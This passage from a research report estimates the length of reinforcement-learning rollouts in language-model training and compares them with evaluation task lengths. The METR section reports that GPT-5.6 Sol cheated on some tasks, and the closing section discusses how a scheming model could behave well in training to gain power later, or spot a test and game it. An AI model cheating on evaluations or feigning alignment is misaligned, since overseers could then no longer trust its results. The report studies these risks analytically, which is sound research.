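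Rollout length can't be calculated from prices either. Interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and Barber and Denain quote an estimate by Mechanize, which builds training environments, of about $2,400 in computing costs per task during reinforcement learning. Some interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a laboratory made 128 attempts at a task, $2,400 would come to $18.75 per attempt. At Composer 2.5's retail prices, the 50-turn example would cost about 50 cents, so $18.75 could pay for a very long rollout. But if the laboratory returned to the task ten times during training, making 128 attempts each time, it would have less than $2 per attempt. The $2,400 also has to cover updating the model.

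### Whether closed laboratories train on longer rollouts

The largest closed laboratories can afford more computing than open developers, but that does not establish that they train on much longer rollouts. Cassano contrasted Cursor's tens of thousands of processors with the millions at the big laboratories, and Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. OpenAI's statement that it trained a model for long-running tasks is more specific evidence of long rollouts, because it concerns the purpose of the training.

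A laboratory could also use a larger budget for bigger models, more tasks or more attempts at each task. The 128 attempts that some interviewees mentioned would process about 279 million tokens if each resembled the 50-turn example. With 500 turns per attempt and no summaries, the total would be over 90 times as large. Caching would reduce the computation needed, but the laboratory would still have to decide whether longer attempts were the best use of its processors.

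Very long rollouts also slow down learning. Cassano pointed out that longer rollouts make it harder to work out which actions deserve credit for the result. According to Dzhulgakov, Composer 2's training updated the model every five to fifteen minutes. At that rate, a week-long rollout would span about 670 to 2,000 updates, far more than the 16-step gap in the SemiAnalysis experiments. A laboratory could update its model less often or train only on the recent part of each rollout, but ordinary week-long rollouts would be difficult to use efficiently.

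Open developers are also not far behind. Moonshot reports agentic reinforcement learning at a million tokens for Kimi K3, so a closed laboratory would have to exceed that to have the longest rollouts. Composer 2, which Cursor trained from the open model Kimi K2.5, scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, 58.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same software it used for the test, which probably helped, and the model trailed GPT-5.4 on two public benchmarks. Still, the performance gap is small, which gives little reason to infer that closed laboratories use much longer rollouts.

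A product's running time or context window cannot establish how long its training rollouts were. SUPO's agents, for example, became more accurate when they could work for longer in testing than in training. A closed model could likewise run for days even if its training attempts lasted only hours. The open models show that an advertised context window is an equally poor guide.

The laboratories' silence is also weak evidence that their rollouts are unusually long. A company might hide such lengths from competitors, but Alibaba and Z.ai, which released their models' weights, also gave no limits for most of their agentic training. Cassano declined to discuss Cursor's reward signal or how it extracts more information from each rollout, but he spoke openly about extending rollouts to millions of tokens. Cursor, at least, seems to guard rollout length less closely than its methods of learning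 from rollouts.

OpenAI's longest training rollouts probably exceed the 32,000 to 131,000 tokens that the open coding projects allowed, given the work it trained its model to do. There is much less reason to think that its typical rollouts are longer than Moonshot's or DeepSeek's. There is too little evidence to say with much confidence that Anthropic's or Google's longest rollouts exceed the open projects' limits.

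## How reported lengths have changed since 2024

Published limits on training rollouts rose from 1,024 tokens for DeepSeekMath in February 2024 to about a million for Kimi K3 in July 2026. These limits are not directly comparable, because DeepSeekMath's applied to a single mathematics answer and Kimi K3's applies to an agent's whole context, including the text its tools return. Developers have published too few average lengths to show how quickly typical rollouts grew.

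### The 2024 baseline

DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath on about 144,000 school and competition mathematics questions. *DeepSeekMath* gives a batch size of 1,024. If that number counts answers, a batch held at most 1,048,576 tokens, or 1,024 per answer. *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (Laurent, 2026) gives K3's context window as 1,048,576 tokens, so one K3 rollout could hold as much text as 1,024 of DeepSeekMath's longest answers.

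The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of open models, in November 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, or 1,024 for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A correct answer earned 10 and a wrong one 0, but an answer that reached the limit without ending received a penalty of 10. In Skywork-OR1's training the following year, an answer cut off at the limit earned the same reward as a wrong one.

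The final training run for Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model covered 400,000 rollouts, which could contain at most 819 million generated tokens in total. The maximum for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described two months later, was about 260 times as high. R1-Zero had 13 times as many rollouts, and its final limit on the length of each rollout was 32 times as high.

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but does not appear to have published the length of o1's training rollouts. The 2024 baseline therefore comes from open projects that trained on fairly short problems. Since o1 reasoned at length before answering, its rollouts were probably much longer than 2,048 tokens. Part of the jump in reported lengths in January 2025 may come from what developers chose to publish rather than from changes in training.

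### Limits and lengths from 2024 to 2026

The table covers training only. Token limits for single answers mostly count what the model writes, while limits for agents also count tool results.

| Date | Model or project | Kind of task | Token limit | Limit on turns or tool calls | Realised length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | Mathematics | 1,024 | One answer | Not disclosed |
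| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | Mathematics, following instructions | 2,048 | One answer | Shown only in charts |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reasoning | 32,768, then 65,536 | One answer | Hundreds to thousands of tokens |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Reasoning | 128,000 | One answer | Grew; average not disclosed |
| 2025 | DAPO | Mathematics | 20,480 | One answer | About 5,000 tokens |
| 2025 | Light-R1 | Mathematics | 24,000 | One answer | About 9,000 tokens |
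| 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Reasoning | 64,000 | One answer | Not disclosed |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder | Software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 2025 | Nebius | Software | 65,000, then 131,000 | 40, then 80 | Not disclosed for training |
| 2025 | SA-SWE-32B | Software | 32,000 | 50 | 18 turns, rising to 25 |
| 2025 | SUPO | Search | 64,000 at once; 192,000 in all | 100 | Nearly all above 61,000 tokens |
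| 2026 | SWE-Master | Software | 108,000 | 150 | Grew; average not disclosed |
| 2026 | GLM-5 | Software, search | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 2026 | Composer 2 | Software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 50 turns, as a rough example |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Reasoning, agents | Probably 1 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General, agents, coding | About 1 million | Not in the abstract or announcement | Not in the abstract or announcement |

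Only DAPO, Light-R1 and SA-SWE-32B have a numerical average from training. All three averages date from 2025, and two are in tokens while the other is in turns, so the table can be used to calculate growth only in the limits, not in realised length.

### How fast the limits grew

The time a limit takes to double, assuming steady growth, is

doubling time = months elapsed / log₂(final limit / starting limit)

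The comparison ends with K3 because it has the longest training context with a firm date. The abstract of *Kimi K3* mentions reinforcement learning at a million tokens, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* adds that Moonshot could run such an experiment on a few hundred processors. The calculation below assumes that "a million" means 1,048,576 tokens, the size of K3's context window, and that k1.5's window is 131,072 tokens.

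| Starting point | Starting limit (tokens) | Growth by July 2026 | Months elapsed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | 1,024 | 1,024 times | 29 | 2.9 months |
| Tülu 3, November 2024 | 2,048 | 512 times | 20 | 2.2 months |
| R1-Zero's first limit, January 2025 | 32,768 | 32 times | 18 | 3.6 months |
| R1-Zero's final limit, January 2025 | 65,536 | 16 times | 18 | 4.5 months |
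| Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | 131,072 | 8 times | 18 | 6.0 months |

With the same end point, the doubling time ranges from 2.2 to 6 months. If growth continued for another 18 months, the limit would reach about 8 million tokens at the slower rate and about 290 million at the faster one.

Kimi k1.5 is probably the best starting point because the same company reported both the starting and later figures, and both describe the context used in reinforcement learning. Starting points from 2024 make growth look faster because they include the one-time switch from short answers to long reasoning.

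The choice of end point affects the trend just as much. SWE-Master's 2026 limit of 108,000 tokens is lower than k1.5's from January 2025, so a line between the two would slope downwards. A line ending at K3 would instead track the highest limit published so far, which cannot fall, and would show little about what most developers do.

### Longer answers, more turns and shorter histories

The token limit on a single answer grew quickly and then mostly stopped. It rose 64-fold in 11 months, from 1,024 tokens for DeepSeekMath to 65,536 for R1-Zero. The later limits for GLM-4.5, MiniMax's M1 and Mellum2 were below k1.5's context window. The limit may have kept growing at companies that no longer disclose it, such as DeepSeek.

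The later growth came mainly from agents, whose contexts fill up with tool results as they take more turns. The example agent from the first section adds 1,600 tokens to its context in each turn but writes only 400 of them. In a million-token window, it could take about 650 turns and write about 261,000 tokens. Counting only the tokens the model writes, the maximum length has doubled since k1.5, although the context limit has grown eightfold.

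A hypothetical K3 rollout of that length would process about 342 million tokens, compared with roughly 66,000 for R1-Zero's longest answer. Relative to R1-Zero's final limit, the K3 rollout would have 4 times as many generated tokens, 16 times the context and about 5,200 times as many processed tokens. Caching would avoid most of the extra computation.

Agents that summarise or discard their history further complicate the trend, because their rollouts can be longer than their context windows. The Context-Folding agent's window was the same size as R1-Zero's first limit, but its total budget was ten times as large, so comparing only context windows would miss the increase. Cursor reports that Composer 2's rollouts can extend to millions of tokens. Some may be longer than any of K3's, even though K3's window is five times as large as Composer 2's.

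### Who publishes, and who keeps rollouts short

Published rollout lengths come from small projects, which tend to list all their settings, and from a few large developers, which choose which figures to disclose. Moonshot advertises long context as a strength, but a company with unremarkable limits has less reason to publish them, so the longest figures may come from developers with unusually long rollouts. The published figures could also understate typical lengths if the closed laboratories use longer rollouts than Moonshot.

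Small projects often keep their limits low to save computing time. *SHAPE of Thinking* (August 2026) reports a limit of 2,048 tokens for training on mathematics problems, the same as Tülu 3's 21 months earlier. Each run had 200 training steps and took 3 to 3.5 hours on two processors. The average limit across all published projects would show much slower growth than the highest limits do, partly because researchers keep running small experiments.

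A limit can also be based on the lengths a model already produces. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a limit of 16,000 tokens, chosen so that fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded it at the start of training. The models had between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and some experiments used a limit of 8,000 tokens.

Responses can get shorter during training even when a project later raises its token limit, so the limits alone don't show how length changed. NVIDIA's *Training Math Reasoning Model with Reinforcement Learning* describes a first stage with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The average response on the training problems fell to 3,500 tokens, or 44% of the limit, and began to grow only after 450 steps. Meanwhile, accuracy on those problems rose from 65% to over 80%. NVIDIA then raised the limit to 16,000 tokens.

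Large developers also train their models to write less. DeepSeek and Cursor penalise length, and Moonshot's Toggle alternates between tight and loose token budgets. For K3, Moonshot began with the largest budget and gave a reward of −1 to rollouts that exceeded the budget for their problem. It then lowered the budgets to produce the versions that reason less, whereas the staged limits of 2025 rose during training. K3 could therefore have had short rollouts for much of its training despite its million-token context.

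### Memory and time

Longer token limits require more hardware, even for small models. NVIDIA's *GRPO on DeepScaler*, a guide to training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, specifies at least one server with eight A100 GPUs for a limit of 8,000 tokens and two servers for limits of 16,000 to 24,000.

Generating a long rollout requires keeping a cache of the earlier text in memory. In Moonshot's K3, 69 of the 93 attention layers store a fixed-size summary, and the other 24 store data for every token. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, this reduces the growth of the cache from 105 to 27 kibibytes per token. At a million tokens, one rollout would need about 27 gibibytes instead of 105, and a group of 16 would need about 435 instead of 1,670. Moonshot also moves parts of the cache to the servers' ordinary memory when the processors run short of their own.

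Partial rollouts, which Moonshot also used for K3, make time less of an obstacle to long rollouts. For K3, generation pauses once a set fraction of the rollouts has finished. If that fraction were 80%, generation for a batch of 512 would pause after 410 had finished, and the other 102 would resume later. K3's tools add little delay in some tasks, since the model's computation can take up about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime. With so little delay, the 650-turn rollout above would last about an hour and a half at 50 tokens per second.

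Learning from a rollout takes more memory than generating it. To work out how each weight should change, the training system normally keeps the intermediate results of every calculation for the prompt and for all the responses in the group. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LongStraw*, describe a way to avoid this when several short responses share one very long prompt:

1. The system reads the prompt once and keeps only the information that later tokens need.
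2. It recalculates one response at a time, works out how that response should change the weights, and discards the intermediate results.
3. After the last response, it adds up the changes and updates the model once.

The memory for intermediate results then depends on the longest response instead of the prompt and the whole group. The cost is that the update becomes incomplete. If z is the stored information about the prompt, θ the weights and ℓ the training loss, the full gradient is

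∇ℓ = ∂ℓ/∂θ (with z held fixed) + (∂ℓ/∂z) × (∂z/∂θ)

LongStraw calculates only the first term, so the model learns to write a better response given how it already processes the prompt, but gets no direct signal for improving that processing.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.6-27B using eight H20 processors. At 2,097,152 tokens, increasing the group from two responses to eight added only 0.2 gigabytes to peak memory. They then completed eight updates at 4,456,448 tokens, with eight responses per update, but kept the stored prompt from one update to the next even though the model had changed.

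The Qwen tests measured whether training would fit in memory, not whether the model improved. The researchers supplied the responses and rewards in advance and trained only about 117 million added weights. They did not show that the eight processors' copies of those weights stayed identical after an update.

A second test ran the whole process once, from generating responses to updating weights. GLM-5.2, running on 32 H20 GPUs, generated two responses to a mathematics problem with the context set to about two million tokens. The responses received rewards of +1 and −1, and the system made one update, again only to added weights. The stored prompt took up 2,097,152 of the model's 2,097,168 token positions, leaving room for a response of about 16 tokens.

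LongStraw therefore does not belong in the growth calculation, even though its contexts are longer than K3's. It shows that a few dozen processors can handle one very long prompt, which could help an agent that reads a large collection of documents before giving a short answer. But most agents write a little in every turn. If the system treated everything before the last turn of the 50-turn example as the prompt, the model would learn from only 400 of the 20,000 tokens it wrote. To learn from all 20,000 this way, the system would have to recalculate each of the 50 turns separately, with a different stored history each time.

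## How training rollouts compare with the tasks models are evaluated on

Evaluators usually state a task's length in human working time, while developers state a rollout's length in tokens, turns or computer time. Evaluators now test models on tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or longer, and most training rollouts with published times last minutes or tens of minutes. These figures alone don't show that models train on much shorter work than evaluators give them, because the comparison changes a great deal once both lengths are in the same unit.

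### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as

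P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% time horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but it would reach 95% only on tasks of about 38 minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% threshold reveals little about whether a model is reliable.

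The percentage is an average over many tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describe METR's results for later models:

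| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours | METR considers none of the three robust |

GPT-5.6 Sol has three values because it cheated on some tasks. Those attempts count as failures in the lowest value, are left out of the middle one, and count as successes in the highest. The other intervals are wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Only 5 of its 228 take people 16 hours or more. Lee also relays a warning from METR's David Rein that these estimates are very noisy.

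The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time of the horizons was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

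METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones. The values in the table predate the update.

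METR describes a time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for 12 hours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* provides an extreme example by testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out its reasoning. The model still succeeded half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, although the estimate is rough because Astra solved most of the test set. Since the model writes little besides its answer in such a test, a task that takes a person half an hour can require only a very short rollout.

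### Human time

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified resemble those that open projects use to train coding agents, and the benchmark includes estimates of how long they would take a person. Developers OpenAI hired to check the benchmark in 2024 estimated that 39% of the 500 issues would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. Tasks in open training sets would probably take a similar amount of time. Nebius, for example, left out tasks with large solutions.

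By this measure, training looks far behind. Nine in ten of the SWE-bench issues are estimated to take an hour or less, so a 12-hour task is at least 12 times as long. Some of the gap arises because the SWE-bench estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers with little or no background on the project. The same bug would therefore take longer to fix on METR's scale.

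Multiplying human time by the same factor also does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a steady relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. It therefore increased much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time. If the same holds for SWE-bench issues, most of the variation in their human durations has little bearing on how hard they are for a model, but METR's longest tasks are harder.

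An agent's success can depend more on the kind of task than on how long the task would take a human. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four human hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

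Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these results to argue that METR's measure greatly overstates what models can do in practice. He calculates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents achieve on internal work and 41 times as long as those of Google's agents. For the best models in September, he estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities, and METR did not measure it, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

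Like most reinforcement learning tasks, METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can check. In that respect they are more like training tasks than like OpenAI's daily research, even when they take people much longer than a typical training task does.

### Tokens

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord uses METR's tests to estimate how long rollouts would have to be if developers trained models on tasks at the edge of the models' ability. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task in HCAST, one of the task sets it uses to measure time horizons. With that budget, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about 1 million of those tokens were output, and concludes that training on such tasks would take more than 1 million output tokens per rollout.

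Nebius's highest limit in training was 131,000 tokens, and 16 million is about 122 times that. The ratio is misleading, because METR's budget counts processed tokens, including the history that the model rereads at every turn, while Nebius's limit applies to the context at one moment. The example agent from the first section processes 800n² + 3,600n tokens in n turns:

| Turns | Tokens generated | Final context | Processed tokens |
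|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | 84,000 | 2.2 million |
| 79 | 31,600 | 130,400 | 5.3 million |
| 139 | 55,600 | 226,400 | 16.0 million |

After 79 turns, the agent has processed 5.3 million tokens and almost reached Nebius's context limit. It would use up METR's token budget after 139 turns. METR therefore allowed about three times as many processed tokens as Nebius, enough for a context about 1.7 times as long.

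The example also suggests that Ord's guess of 1 million output tokens may be too high, because the agent writes only 55,600 tokens before its budget runs out. In evaluation, SWE-Master's agent read about 171 tokens for every token it wrote. At that ratio, a budget of 16 million tokens would include about 93,000 output tokens.

Ord's figure could still be right for a model that reasons at length in every turn. An agent that wrote 20,000 tokens in each of 50 turns would write 1 million tokens. If the software deleted the reasoning after each turn and kept only 400 tokens of what the agent wrote in that turn, the rollout would process about 3.2 million tokens. If it kept everything, the total would be about 27 million, well over METR's budget.

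The budget was also a maximum, and Ord acknowledges that it is unclear how many output tokens o3 typically used or when more tokens stopped helping. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, which suggests that it tries to set budgets that most attempts won't reach.

The token limits in developers' own tests are even closer to those used in training. SA-SWE-32B and SWE-Master could use 19–25% more tokens in evaluation than in training, and Nebius used the same context limit for both. DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash's coding agents with a million-token context window, which was probably also the limit in reinforcement learning.

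### Turns and hours

METR does not report how many turns its agents take or how long they run, because running time varies greatly with the provider and the software around the model. It says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They write code faster and take fewer actions, since they often get a program right on the first try and need to look up less.

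The table gives a rough conversion, taking "several" to mean five. It assumes that each turn takes 18 seconds and adds 1,600 tokens, as in the earlier examples, and that the agent keeps its whole history.

| Time for a person | Time for the agent | Turns | Final context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 27 | 47,000 |
| 2 hours | 24 minutes | 80 | 132,000 |
| 12 hours | 2.4 hours | 480 | 772,000 |
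| 16 hours | 3.2 hours | 640 | 1,028,000 |

On these assumptions, Nebius's limits of 80 turns and 131,000 tokens are enough for a task that takes a person about two hours, and Kimi K3's million-token context is enough for one that takes almost 16 hours. A different speed would change these figures in proportion, and an agent that condensed its history could handle much longer tasks in the same window. Still, a developer would not need week-long rollouts to train a model on tasks as long as the longest in METR's original range.

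The time the agent spends on the longest tasks is within the range that some training systems already handle. SemiAnalysis recorded a coding rollout of just over two hours, and 1% of DeepSeek's sandboxes lasted more than three hours. METR's evaluations probably do not involve much longer attempts. METR expects the roughly 1,000 runs for one model to finish in about a day when nothing breaks, so few runs can last longer than a day.

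The conversion works only for agents that use text. Epoch AI calculates that an agent recording two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, would fill a million-token window in about half an hour. The text-based agent in the example would take about three hours to fill the same window.

Some tests run far longer than any published time for a training rollout. Moonshot gave K3 up to 24 hours to speed up code for graphics processors, and OpenAI's agents worked for days in the cybersecurity evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. These are actual running times, not estimates of how long the work would take a person.

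### How much a model can learn from a long rollout

Ord's main concern is how little information a long rollout gives the model. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. With a rollout of 1 million output tokens, the model therefore receives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord compares this with about 3 bits per token in pre-training and concludes that frontier reinforcement learning provides something like a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing.

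The ratio depends on his guess about output. With the 55,600 to 93,000 tokens calculated above, pre-training would still offer roughly 170,000 to 280,000 times as much information per token, about a tenth of the ratio his own figures give.

Ord raises several objections to his own argument. His calculation gives the most a model could learn, and models may learn less than that in either kind of training. He also notes that information about whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pre-training text, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use.

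Scoring partial success would raise the maximum information a reward can carry above one bit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. SWE-MILE goes further by giving credit for progress during the rollout. If an agent earned credit at ten separate points in a rollout of 55,600 tokens, and each provided one bit, the rollout would still provide only about 0.0002 bits per token.

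DeepSeek's on-policy distillation provides far more feedback than one reward per rollout, because the new model learns from the specialists at every token. This makes it easier to pass on skills from long tasks, but the specialists first have to learn those skills through reinforcement learning, where feedback is still limited.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what models learn more than their skill at a particular task. He points to DeepMind's game-playing agents, which became superhuman at the games they trained on but often got worse at one game when they trained on another. If he is right, reinforcement learning on short software tasks might make models excellent at programming without making them better at managing a month-long project.

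### Whether training lags behind evaluation

The first argument that training rollouts are shorter than evaluation tasks is that training on long tasks takes much more compute than evaluating on them. An evaluator needs only a few attempts at each task, while a developer needs many attempts at thousands of tasks. At the example's rates, METR's six runs on a 480-turn task would process about 1.1 billion tokens in total. A training step with 512 such rollouts would process about 95 billion, before any caching.

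Models also succeed less often on harder tasks, so a developer needs more attempts as well as longer ones. Epoch AI makes this point about choosing research directions, where months can pass before anyone knows whether a choice was good. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, compared with 72% for a group of 128. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal for GRPO.

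Long rollouts slow researchers down too. Epoch AI quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that experiments become much harder to iterate on when models take three hours to respond. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need the results of one to decide on the next.

Suitable tasks are also scarce. METR needed only a few long tasks for its original measure, but still had just five that take people 16 hours or more. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 agentic tasks, and building about as many tasks of 16 hours or more, each with a reliable automatic check, would be far harder. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. In one of several such tasks in METR's new set, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of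 the evaluations useful.

These arguments give good reasons to expect very long tasks to be uncommon in training, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little to establish how long their rollouts are. Under the conversion above, Moonshot's million-token context would already be enough for most of METR's original tasks, and agents that summarise their history can continue beyond their context window.

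For the open coding projects, the comparison depends on whether length is measured in human time or in tokens and turns. METR's longest tasks probably take humans at least ten times as long as these projects' training tasks. But the projects' token and turn limits in training would let an agent attempt many of METR's shorter tasks, and are close to the limits the projects use in their own tests. If the training tasks are short, it is mainly because of what they ask the agent to do, and raising the limits would not make them longer.

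### Experiments beyond the trained length

A model might also handle long tasks without having trained on them, by reusing skills it learned on shorter ones. Several projects have tested models with longer rollout limits than they had in training, with mixed results.

SUPO gives the strongest positive result, since its search agents became more accurate when they could write more summaries in testing than in training. Each part of the rollout still fit in the same 64,000-token window, so the agents went through more rounds of searching and summarizing but never worked with a longer context than in training.

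RC3 trained its research agents on shortened histories, but they still performed well when evaluated with their full histories. The agents in AgentGym-RL also benefited from having more turns at evaluation than in training.

Reasoning models often don't use the extra tokens when the output limit is raised. After its first stage of training, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B gave short answers in testing, even when the limit was four times the one used in that stage. Moonshot's finding of length overfitting is consistent with this.

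Training incentives probably explain much of the contrast. Skywork-OR1 scored unfinished answers as failures, which taught the model to be brief. SUPO and RC3 did not put the same pressure on their agents to finish early. If so, the penalty for reaching the limit may hinder generalisation more than the limit itself does. None of these experiments varied the penalty alone, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

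Success over a few hundred turns does not guarantee success over thousands. Epoch AI describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Some models went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. OpenAI chose to train a model to remember instructions on long rollouts instead of relying on generalisation.

### Rollout length and arguments about scheming

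Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could scheme by behaving well during training in order to gain power later. Such a model would need goals that extend beyond its training tasks. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an "episode" as the span of time over which training gives the model an incentive to optimise its results, and a "beyond-episode goal" as one that concerns what happens afterwards.

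In most agentic training, the episode in Carlsmith's sense is one rollout, because the reward depends on the result of that rollout. Pausing a rollout or summarising its history does not shorten the episode if the final reward still applies to everything the model wrote. The episode could be longer than a rollout if training also reinforced actions for their effects on later attempts. During training at OpenAI, agents left messages that other agents could read. Under GRPO, an agent that leaves a useful message gets no credit for a later agent's success at a different task, because its advantage depends only on rewards within its own group of rollouts. But if a developer compared several versions of a model and kept the one with the best overall results, this could favour models whose agents help each other.

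If rollouts are short, training gives the model no direct reward for results that arrive days or months later, and it somewhat discourages pursuing them at the expense of the task. In Nebius's first stage, each turn after the tenth lowered the reward by about 0.033, so an agent that spent three such turns on a project of its own would lose about 0.1. This supports Rohin Shah's view that a deceptive model would most likely seek reward within the length of its training tasks.

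Training on short rollouts doesn't discourage a longer-term goal if having that goal doesn't lower the reward. A scheming model would try to do well in training because good results serve its later aims, so its rewards would be indistinguishable from those of a model that simply wants to complete the task. Short rollouts may also produce goals that have no time limit. An agent rewarded for making tests pass might come to care about whether the software works, including after the rollout ends.

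Running time can also understate how far ahead a task requires the model to plan. An agent could manage a company for ten simulated years in a one-hour rollout. Training would reward it for accepting early losses in return for later profits, even though the rollout would be short by every measure of length that developers report. Whether this prepares the model to pursue goals in the real world depends on how it generalises, as it does when a model trained on short software issues attempts a 12-hour task.

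Longer rollouts would strengthen the case for concern about goals that extend beyond the episode, but would not settle it. Carlsmith suspects that training on long episodes makes such goals somewhat more likely, because a model that already plans over a long period needs a smaller change to acquire them. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with short and long rollout limits, then giving each a choice between finishing its task quickly and securing a benefit that arrives only after the rollout ends. A difference in their choices would be evidence that rollout length affects a model's goals. If neither model chose the later benefit, the result would be harder to interpret, because a scheming model might recognise the test and choose to finish the task.
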